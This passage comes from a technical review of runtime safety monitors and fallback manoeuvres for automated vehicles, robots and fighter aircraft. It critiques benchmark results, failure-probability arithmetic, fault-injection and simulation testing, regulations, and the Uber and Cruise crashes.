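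The researchers then altered the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the detector of unfamiliar images caught nearly all of those errors. It also needlessly rejected 67% of all images, because the network could still find the runway in them. With moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the blur barely affected the four measurements, and the detector caught only about one error in six. Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera but much less so for fog, when pilots most need help finding the runway.

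### A fuzzy-logic monitor for missed cars

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor whose reasoning people can read. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which an image can partly belong to a category. It compares the weather, road type, time of day and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness with typical examples it found during training. Each example has a rule that predicts whether the car's object detector will work reliably in similar conditions.

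Training on 6,127 frames from real drives produced ten rules. Two of them predicted unreliable detection, one for dark city streets on clear nights and one for certain overcast streets during the day. Salvi and colleagues used the rules to define an operational design domain, which included 87% of their 2,626 test frames. They then compared the fuzzy monitor with other classifiers on those frames, counting a frame as hazardous if the object detector missed a car in the region ahead.

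| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Sum of the two | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.0038 | 0.43 |
| **Naive Bayes** | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.0057 | 0.39 |
| **Decision tree** | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.0049 | 0.40 |
| **Neural network** | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.0057 | 0.77 |
| **Fuzzy logic** | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

The fuzzy monitor's safety gain on hazardous frames was zero, although according to the paper's abstract it increased safety more than the alternatives while keeping the system available. It reduced availability by far the least, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain without reducing availability at all. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because the car was already operating only in suitable conditions. Yet the neural network caught about 85% of the hazards in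 those conditions, although it also needlessly rejected 77% of all frames.

A residual hazard of 0.0050 corresponds to about 11 frames, which is too few to settle the matter. A monitor that misses all 11 could still have a true detection rate of up to 24%. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should also be the same for every monitor, since the object detector and the frames did not change. The paper does not explain why it varies from about 9 frames to 13.

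The fuzzy monitor did little better when the researchers counted every missed object, dangerous or not. It rejected about 3% of frames and caught about 4% of the frames that had a missed object. Its readable rules may still help engineers define where a car should operate, which was the work's other purpose.

### Predicting a planner's mistakes

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors for VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They used 5,119 frames from recorded drives. A plan counted as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over the next three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. By this standard, 31% of the plans failed.

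| Information available to the monitor | Method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal values from the front camera** | Unfamiliarity | 0.50 |
| **Internal values from the overhead view** | Unfamiliarity | 0.53 |
| **Internal values of the planner** | Error prediction | 0.84 |
| **Car's motion, driving command and planned path** | Error prediction | 0.90 |
| **Both of the last two** | Error prediction | 0.89 |

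A trained error predictor did well here, while unfamiliarity was useless. The best predictor used only 24 numbers, such as the car's speed and the points on its planned path, and adding 512 internal values did not improve it. Unfamiliarity worked better on another network, which maps the lanes around the car. It reached 0.73 there, but a predictor that used only the finished map reached 0.83.

A score of 0.90 mostly measures how well a monitor predicts disagreement with a human driver. A plan that brakes a little earlier than the human did may count as a failure without being dangerous. When Advani and colleagues tested how well monitors identified plans that would bring the car within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, every monitor they tried scored only about 0.70.

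A monitor can also score highly by recognising an easy pattern. For plans that pointed in the wrong direction, the best monitors reached 0.92. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone scored 0.80. Among sharply curved paths, where most of these errors occur, all the monitors scored close to chance. A company could therefore raise its score by adding more straight roads to the test.

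The car also never drove the planned paths, because the data were recordings of human driving. The test therefore cannot show whether an alarm would have come in time to prevent anything.

### Failure detectors for robot arms

*SAFE* tested its error predictor on simulated household tasks with three vision-language-action models, and on another simulated benchmark. On tasks not in its training data, the predictor's average area under the curve was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Methods based on the model's uncertainty about its next movement did worst, at 0.54 to 0.62.

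Ma and colleagues later repeated the household test with three training tasks instead of seven. The table compares the results on unseen tasks, all obtained with the same simple type of network.

| Robot's model | *SAFE*, original test | *SAFE*, repeated with fewer training tasks | *FailureSpot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenVLA** | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **π₀-FAST** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| **π₀** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

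The scores fell for all three models, and for OpenVLA the detector was little better than guessing. Other details of the two tests may have differed, but a detector for unfamiliar tasks should not depend heavily on which tasks its developers chose. Labelling the moment of failure helped a great deal with two of the models but did not help with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

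Rajaprakash and colleagues included a baseline, a constant alarm that predicts failure on every run. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are real and the detector catches most failures. On a real arm controlled by π₀, *SAFE* scored 0.41 and the best version of *SAFECAST* 0.58, but the constant alarm scored 0.73 because more than half of the test runs failed. The detectors' scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of them poor, so a well-chosen threshold might have beaten the constant alarm. In simulation, even the detectors' average scores were higher than the constant alarm's.

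### One hazardous frame in a million

A constant alarm would be absurd on a system that rarely fails. If *h* is the share of frames that are hazardous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Suppose that one frame in a million is hazardous, and that a monitor detects 99% of hazardous frames and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the others. In a million frames, it would raise about one real alarm and 5,000 false ones. At ten frames a second, a car would get a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

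The VAD monitors had much worse rates than these. When the best of them rejected a fifth of the frames, it caught about 57% of the failures and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. In the test, 89% of its alarms were real, because nearly a third of the plans failed. If only one frame in a million had a failure, about 1 alarm in 59,000 would be real at the same rates.

For the same reason, *SAFE* is misleading when it describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − *α*". Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 80% of failures. If the robot fails in half of its runs, 94% of alarms are real, but if it fails once in 1,000 runs, fewer than 2% of alarms are real.

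Persistence checks, such as the Munich monitor's wait for three scans in a row, can reduce false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.005³, or about one in 8 million. The monitor would still detect 97% of hazards that lasted for all three frames. With one such hazard per million sets of three frames, about 89% of alarms would be real.

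Successive frames are almost identical, however, so low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame, a check over three frames removes only 19% of false alarms, and roughly 1 in 4,000 of the remaining alarms is real. A check over ten frames would remove only about 61%.

The checks also take time. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, and waiting for nine more takes 0.9 seconds. In 0.9 seconds, a car at 30 km/h travels 7.5 metres, almost its whole stopping distance. Salvi and colleagues assume in their example that the car loses track of a stopped vehicle after nine missed frames and that five more misses lead to a crash. A three-frame check that began when the car lost track would use more than half of the remaining time.

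A persistence check therefore works best against brief, random errors such as sensor noise. For lasting errors, engineers need a different source of information, such as a second sensor that low sun doesn't affect.

### From a benchmark score to a reliability claim

Bensalem and colleagues write a network's probability of failure on demand as a sum over all possible inputs:

probability of failure = Σ [1 if the network fails on *x*, otherwise 0] × *Op*(*x*)

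*Op*(*x*) is the chance that input *x* comes up in operation. A benchmark replaces these chances with proportions its makers chose. For its real-robot tests, *SAFE* collected exactly 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. In one of its simulated tests, it left out a task because the robot succeeded at it 98% of the time.

Leaving out a task with hardly any failures is sensible when comparing detectors, since it provides little information. But a controller good enough for public roads would also rarely fail. More failures in a test do not in themselves change the detection rate, but a mature controller's failures are probably stranger than an immature one's.

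Researchers can also make a monitor look better by choosing its threshold after seeing the results. Advani and colleagues avoided this by fixing all thresholds using the training data. Ma and colleagues tried 15 settings on the test tasks and reported that, at the most accurate one, alarms came before the average moment of failure. A robot's operator would have to pick the setting in advance.

Even with a fair threshold, the tests include too few failures to show that a monitor is reliable enough for a vehicle. By the rule of three, a detector that caught all 30 failures on a task might still miss one in ten. Guerin and colleagues add that any result applies only to the network and operating conditions tested.

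A benchmark is much better at ruling a monitor out than at showing that it is reliable. If a monitor catches few more errors than random rejection would, as the detector of unfamiliar runway images did, its makers have no basis for relying on it in service. A good score justifies a more realistic test. In that test, the false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the rate of missed errors, because ordinary driving supplies many harmless frames.

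Scores for single frames also leave out what happens after the alarm. Dario and colleagues count every rejected error as a danger removed, but an aircraft about to land still needs to know where the runway is. Guerin and colleagues allow the safety gain to be negative because a needless rejection can itself create a hazard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more direct method, which is to simulate the same scenarios with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did in CARLA.

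## Tests of whether the fallback mode ends safely

After an alarm, the car still has to get out of danger. The fallback mode has to start early enough, the car has to complete the manoeuvre, and it has to come to rest somewhere safe. The chance of a safe outcome on a demand is therefore at least

P(detected) × P(in time | detected) × P(completed | detected, in time) × P(safe resting place | detected, in time, completed)

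The vertical bar means "given that". The product is a minimum because a car may escape harm by luck even after a step fails. The invented figures below are for a car that pulls over when its monitor detects a sensor fault.

| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier steps | Failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor detects the fault** | 99.9% | 1 |
| **Fallback mode starts in time** | 98% | 20 |
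| **Car completes the manoeuvre** | 95% | 49 |
| **Resting place is safe** | 97% | 28 |

All four steps succeed on about 902 demands in 1,000. A monitor that never missed a fault would raise this only to 903, whereas improving the completion rate from 95% to 99% would raise it to 940. Coverage combines all the steps in one figure, so engineers could not tell from it which step to improve.

Each probability has to come from demands that got through the earlier steps. A company might find that its cars pull over successfully 99% of the time in routine tests with working sensors. It should not multiply that figure by the other probabilities if, in real use, the cars pull over mainly after losing a lidar, because the lost lidar may be the one that checks the roadside.

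### What each fallback mode risks

*ISO 23793-1:2024* (iTeh Standards, 2024), the international standard for these manoeuvres, separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. In the simplest, a straight stop, the car brakes and stays stable but doesn't follow the lane. A car can also continue at reduced capability or ask a remote operator for help.

| Fallback mode | What still has to work | When it is more dangerous than carrying on |
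|---|---|---|
| **Hard braking** | Brakes | The alarm is false and another vehicle is close behind |
| **Stopping in lane** | Brakes, and steering on a bend | Traffic is fast, or the car would stop beyond a blind bend or on a railway crossing |
| **Pulling over** | Steering, positioning and sensors facing the roadside | The car cannot tell whether a cyclist is beside it |
| **Continuing at reduced capability** | Everything the slower drive needs, and a correct diagnosis | The fault is minor and the car becomes a slow obstacle on a fast road |
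| **Asking a remote operator** | A data link, a free operator and a safe way to wait | The car blocks traffic while it waits, or the danger is only seconds away |

Hard braking transfers some of the danger to the vehicle behind. If a car at 50 km/h brakes at 7.5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 7.5 m/s², a gap of about 10 metres is enough. But the car then takes 24 metres to stop instead of 13, which could be fatal for a pedestrian in front.

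Stopping in lane may expose a car to danger for longer than driving on. Suppose a car with a failing sensor could reach a motorway exit in one minute or stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for recovery. Driving on is safer unless it is more than 20 times as dangerous per minute as standing still. Driving may well be that dangerous for a car that has lost most of its sensors, but probably not for one that has lost a single redundant camera.

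Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but it requires more driving from a vehicle that may be damaged or unable to detect what is around it. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision.

A remote operator can help with a confusing road layout but not with an imminent crash, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during each second of delay. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, a remote operator also may not drive the car, which its own software continues to do. The operator may tell the car to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes or, after an emergency stop, request a move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

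### Keeping a way out

A car can improve its chances of a safe fallback by keeping a safe response available before any alarm. Zheng and colleagues divide contingency planning into reactive and proactive methods. Reactive planners respond after detecting a fault or inferring what another driver is doing, while proactive planners prepare for several possibilities before the outcome is known. For example, if a vehicle in the next lane might cut in, a reactive planner carries on as normal and makes a cautious stop once it detects the cut-in. A proactive planner chooses a path and speed that leave it a safe response whether or not the vehicle cuts in, and commits to a response later.

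One review finds that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively and increasingly handle uncertainty about other road users proactively. It also finds that methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar scenes rely heavily on tests.

A formal guarantee for a reactive method assumes that the car knows which situation it is in. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a planner that treats a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability exceeds 95%. Even if those estimates are accurate, the planner could be wrong almost one time in 20, and the guarantee would not cover those cases. A fault can also change what the car can do. Engineers may have proved that a car can always stop from a certain range of speeds and distances, but part of that range becomes unsafe if a brake fails.

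### Transferability

Carmakers already rate how easily someone can avoid harm when a hazard arises, but the rating assumes a human driver. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, classifies hazards by severity, how often people are exposed to them, and controllability, which is the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Controllability ranges from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

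Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a counterpart for vehicles without a driver, called transferability. It is the vehicle's ability to switch safely to a fallback mode and reach a minimal risk condition within the fault-tolerant time interval, without creating new hazards. That interval is roughly the time a fault takes to become dangerous if nothing intervenes. The paper presents transferability as a supplement to the existing standard, although one passage describes it as a "replacement construct". Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

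For each demand, testers would record

- how long the car took to detect the fault,
- how long it took to start the fallback mode,
- when it reached the minimal risk condition, and
- the zone in which it stopped.

The record also includes the manoeuvre's success rate, with a confidence interval. Both apply only to a group of similar demands, because a single attempt either succeeds or fails.

A claim of transferability holds only for stated conditions: the part of the operational design domain, the kind of fault, the scene when the demand arises, the type of manoeuvre and the deadline. An overall success rate of 93% reported without these conditions could come from a car that pulls over successfully on 99% of 900 demands on roads with a shoulder, but on only 40% of 100 demands on bridges without one.

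Shinde and colleagues base their ratings on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a short test can't earn a high rating. A car that pulls over successfully 100 times out of 100 has a lower bound of about 97% at 95% confidence. With 95 successes, the bound is about 90%. The ratings run from T0, for a seamless transfer to fully redundant equipment, to T3, for a car with no workable fallback. The paper leaves the numerical thresholds to be set for each kind of vehicle and use.

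The most useful part of the proposal compares the rating a design should earn with the rating its test results support. A car with duplicate steering and braking might have a designed rating of T1, meaning a reliable but limited fallback. If construction blocks the shoulder on part of its route and stopping in lane there is too dangerous, its achievable rating on that stretch is T3. Shinde and colleagues say a gap of two classes invalidates the claim for those conditions, so the makers would have to change the car or keep it off that stretch.

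The deadline needs a clearer definition. Shinde and colleagues require the car to complete the transfer within the fault-tolerant time interval, but their proposed indicator checks only whether the fallback mode starts within that interval. If a fault becomes dangerous after two seconds, a ten-second pull-over would fail the requirement but could still satisfy the indicator.

### Injecting faults

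Faults rarely occur naturally, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They choose a fault and its start time, duration and severity, then observe whether the car reaches safety. In a simulator, software can blank out a camera or delay a brake command. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the car's real computers to a simulated road, so the tests include real processing delays. On a test track, engineers can disconnect a sensor on a moving car and use soft dummies as pedestrians.

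When and where a fault occurs matters as much as the fault itself. A camera failure that hardly tests the fallback mode on an empty, straight road might test it halfway through a lane change.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faults into a simulated car's high-level commands instead of its sensors. The faulty commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its budget for the trip. Such commands can endanger the mission without bringing the car close to a collision. The proposed monitor predicts the consequences of each command several steps ahead. If it predicts that the car will become unsafe or unable to finish, it rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

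Each method faced the same traffic and faults in 108 runs.

| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed | Runs entering a restricted area | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| **Simplex, driving safety only** | 0% | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| **Mission rules, current state only** | 41% | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| **Mission rules and driving safety, with prediction** | 59% | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

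The third row shows that detecting faults can achieve little on its own. That monitor detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often intervened after the mission was in serious trouble. The predictive monitor intervened far less often, and the car completed many more missions with it.

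The Simplex monitor detected nothing because it did not check the mission rules that the faults broke. The success rates measure completed missions, so 73% is not the chance of surviving a dangerous fault. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, but the runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so results might vary more on other routes. Tsai and Hariri deliberately triggered faults near checkpoints and restricted areas, so the test was demanding but does not show how often the fallback would succeed in ordinary service.

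### Sampling rare failures

Some failures of a fallback mode are so rare that ordinary simulation would hardly ever produce them. Rare-event sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects the result. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* on the road and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the test, then over *n* runs

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 if run *i* fails, otherwise 0] × *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ)

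Each failure counts for less if the test made its scenario more common than it is on the road. The *g*(*x*) in the weight cancels out the test's choice of scenarios, so the average over many runs gives the failure rate on the road.

In an invented example, a cyclist is on the shoulder in 1 pull-over in 1,000. The manoeuvre fails in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would produce about one failure in 10,000 runs, too few for a good estimate. If engineers put a cyclist in half of the runs, they get about 500 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need over five million runs to match that.

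The method works well only if engineers have guessed correctly where the failures are. A single failure in a run without a cyclist would have a weight of almost 2 and would triple the estimate. If the test left out a dangerous scenario, no weighting could correct for the omission. The estimate also depends on how often cyclists are present, which has to be measured on real roads. If they were actually present in 1 pull-over in 200, the true failure rate would be five times as high as the estimate, and the error would not show up in the simulation results.

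Another method, called splitting, needs less knowledge of where failures occur. The simulator stops the runs that have come closest to a crash, copies them and continues each copy with different random events. If 1 run in 10 reaches a first stage of danger, 1 in 10 of the runs continued from there reaches a second, and 1 in 10 of those continued from the second crashes, the estimated crash probability is 1 in 1,000. Splitting still depends on realistic traffic and a good measure of how close a run is to a crash.

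### When a simulated success counts for the road

A fallback manoeuvre that fails on the road either fails in the simulator too or passes there by mistake. For the same set of scenarios, this gives

P(fails on the road) ≤ P(fails in the simulator) + P(fails on the road but passes in the simulator)

A million simulated pull-overs can estimate the first term on the right very precisely, but they give no information about the second. To show by direct comparison that the second term is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 real pull-overs, by the rule of three, and these would have to be representative of the demands on the road. They would also have to simulate each one and find no case where the simulator passed a manoeuvre that failed on the road.

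Engineers can reduce the number of real manoeuvres by checking parts of the simulator separately, but they then need to argue that the parts also work together. Simulated braking distances should match track measurements on wet and dry surfaces, and simulated sensors should fail in the same ways as real ones. The simulator should run the software version installed in the car, with the same delays, and simulated drivers behind the car should not react faster than real people. The comparisons have to include faults, because a simulator that is accurate for an undamaged car may be wrong about one with a burst tyre. A track result is also stronger evidence if engineers predicted it than if they adjusted the simulator to fit it afterwards.

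The simulation needs to continue after the car has stopped, because otherwise a stop in a fast lane counts as a success even if a lorry would have hit the car ten seconds later.

### What regulators require

The EU regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when a vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle must also aim to perform one after an accident, and passengers must be able to request one. It must stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for what still works. The vehicle may move again only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone.

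These rules set no minimum success rate for the manoeuvre. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, using accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where available. They must describe how they chose normal, critical and failure scenarios, summarise their assessment of the credibility of their methods and tools, and state the uncertainty of the results. Approval authorities then assess this evidence.

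The vehicle must record when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it reaches the minimal risk condition, along with its position. These records could provide some of the measurements Shinde and colleagues want. But the required timestamps are accurate only to within one second, which is too coarse to measure a detection delay of a few tenths of a second.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for automated valet parking. These vehicles may drive themselves at up to 30 km/h, and must go directly to a minimal risk condition if they detect misuse or damage. A car that appears to have left its permitted area only because of a brief positioning error may continue once it has confirmed its location. This exception avoids some needless stops, but it makes safety depend on the car detecting its positioning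 errors.

A UN forum approved global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One text is a template that countries can write into national law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, would let participating countries recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, those countries have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

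The template requires a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once vehicles are in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance on fallback manoeuvres. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the minimal risk condition, but not how it should get there or exactly where it should stop. The guidance gives examples ranging from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

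China's new mandatory standard is more specific about where a car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard calls for Level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over, to stop at the roadside if that person does not respond. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

The UN rules may leave regulators with little evidence about where cars stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering body that maintains the scale of driving automation, noted that the draft rules required companies to report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. The draft did not require them to report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Unless the final reporting rules differ, a car that stops just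 beyond a blind bend could count as a successful fallback.

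## What the record of deployed systems shows

Counting events on the road gives a distorted measure of how reliable a car's safety monitor is. If the monitor brakes for a pedestrian, nobody finds out whether the car would otherwise have hit that person, and if it fails to brake but the pedestrian steps back in time, the failure usually goes unrecorded.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In an invented example, a fleet's controllers create 1,000 demands in a year. The monitors handle 900 and miss 100, but 90 of the missed demands end harmlessly because someone else gets out of the way. The monitors also brake 600 times when there is no danger.

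| What happened | Number | What the company can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor handled a real demand** | 900 | Braking, no crash |
| **Monitor braked needlessly** | 600 | Braking, no crash |
| **Monitor missed a demand, and no harm followed** | 90 | Nothing unusual |
| **Monitor missed a demand, and a crash followed** | 10 | A crash |

An analyst who counts every intervention as a success gets 1,500 successes and 10 misses. The monitors then appear to miss only 0.7% of demands, when they really miss 10%, and to raise no false alarms. A stricter analyst might count an intervention as justified only if a crash looked certain. Many of the 900 correct interventions would then be counted as false alarms, since most demands would have ended without a crash anyway.

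The number of interventions also overstates the monitors' benefit. Only 1 in 10 of the missed demands led to a crash, and the rest ended safely by luck. If the handled demands were equally dangerous, the monitors' 1,500 interventions prevented about 90 crashes.

Replaying interventions in simulation can solve part of this problem. Engineers take the recording of an intervention, remove the brake command and simulate the rest of the drive using the controller's original plan. Terrosi and colleagues had an easier task in the CARLA simulator, because they could record each crash first and add the monitor afterwards. A recording from a real road shows only how other people reacted to a car that braked, so the simulation has to include assumptions about how they would have reacted if it hadn't. If engineers assume that half the pedestrians would have got out of the way, they will credit the monitor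 with preventing half as many crashes as if they assume that none would have.

Replay can also uncover some silent misses. If a car detects a standing pedestrian at 5 metres, that person was almost certainly there when the car was 15 metres away, so engineers can check whether the monitor should have acted sooner. But a pedestrian whom no sensor picked up will be missing from the replay too.

Developers can also run a monitor with its brake command disconnected while a person drives. If the monitor raises an alarm and the driver continues without incident, the alarm was probably false. This method gives a better count of false alarms in ordinary traffic. It is less useful for counting misses, because the situations in which the monitor should intervene are different when a person drives than when the controller does.

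### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Some of these difficulties shrink when a monitor has a narrow task. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has almost no time left to recover, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

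The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the rule of three puts the failure probability below about 1 in 560. But the flights averaged about 16 recoveries each, presumably in similar conditions, so the recoveries may not have been independent. Counting each flight as a single trial raises the upper bound to about 1 in 34.

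In service, the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before it would have hit the ground. These saves are easier to believe than a car's would be, because the ground can't move out of the way as another road user might, so there is little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

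Acting so late also helps limit false alarms, which the Air Force calls nuisance activations, because a pilot flying low on purpose will normally pull up first. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers adjusted the path predictions, altitude buffers and automatic recoveries to protect pilots in more situations and further reduce nuisance activations.

Misses are also hard to overlook, because a crash leaves wreckage and prompts an investigation. The choice of fallback is simpler than on a road, since an aircraft about to hit the ground nearly always needs to climb. A car that brakes may save a pedestrian in front but endanger a motorcyclist behind.

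The Air Force's totals count only saves. Calculating a probability of failure on demand would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground when the system should have prevented it. Even with no such crashes, ten saves in ten demands would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than about 26% of demands. Assessing false alarms would require the number of nuisance activations per flying hour.

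### What disengagement reports count

For years, companies testing automated cars in California have had to file disengagement reports with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports count how often a car left automated mode because its technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. A better monitor can raise this count by detecting more failures.

Suppose two test cars each get into 100 dangerous situations. The first car's monitor detects 90 of them and hands over control, and the driver notices the other 10, which makes 100 disengagements. The second car's monitor detects only 10. Its driver notices 60 more, and nobody notices the remaining 30, which happen to pass without harm. The second car therefore has 70 disengagements and looks safer, although its monitor missed 90% of the dangerous situations and the first car's missed 10%.

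Most of these reports also concern cars with a person ready to take over, so they provide little evidence about whether a driverless car can stop safely on its own. The best evidence comes from incidents that companies and investigators have described in detail.

### Uber: a monitor that waited

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

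| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies them as a vehicle |
| **5.2 to 2.5** | 45 mph | Lidar classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| **1.5** | 44 mph | Car plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| **1.2** | 43 mph | Car recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
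| **0.2** | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| **0.02** | 39 mph | Operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the tracking history, so it could not work out that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before. If the software had misjudged other pedestrians on those trips without hitting them, crash records would not show it.

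Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although that total doesn't separate out the crashes that followed a needless stop. The delay works like the Munich monitor's wait for three scans but lasts several times as long. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres in one second.

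After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds suggests that braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

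In practice, the fallback was the operator, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and the NTSB concluded that a phone there was the distraction. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

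The car had another monitor, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere. The brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems, which is the function of the switch in a Simplex architecture.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. All 20 variations were of a single crash, so 17 in 20 is not an estimate of the system's success rate in other situations. Even so, the results are good evidence that switching the system off mattered.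 Uber afterwards kept Volvo's system on during automated driving and let its own software brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

### Cruise: a fallback that did harm

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over, stopped, and then pulled to the side of the road with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

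Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, traces the second movement to the software that detects collisions and determines the car's response. The software either kept the car in place or moved it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

Koopman (2024) used two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise to calculate, in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, that the robotaxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. It then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

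A much simpler check limited the harm. The pedestrian's body made a front wheel spin, and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should and brought it to a gradual stop, without recognising that somebody was underneath. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it did not require understanding the scene, but it took effect only after the car had been dragging the pedestrian for about four seconds.

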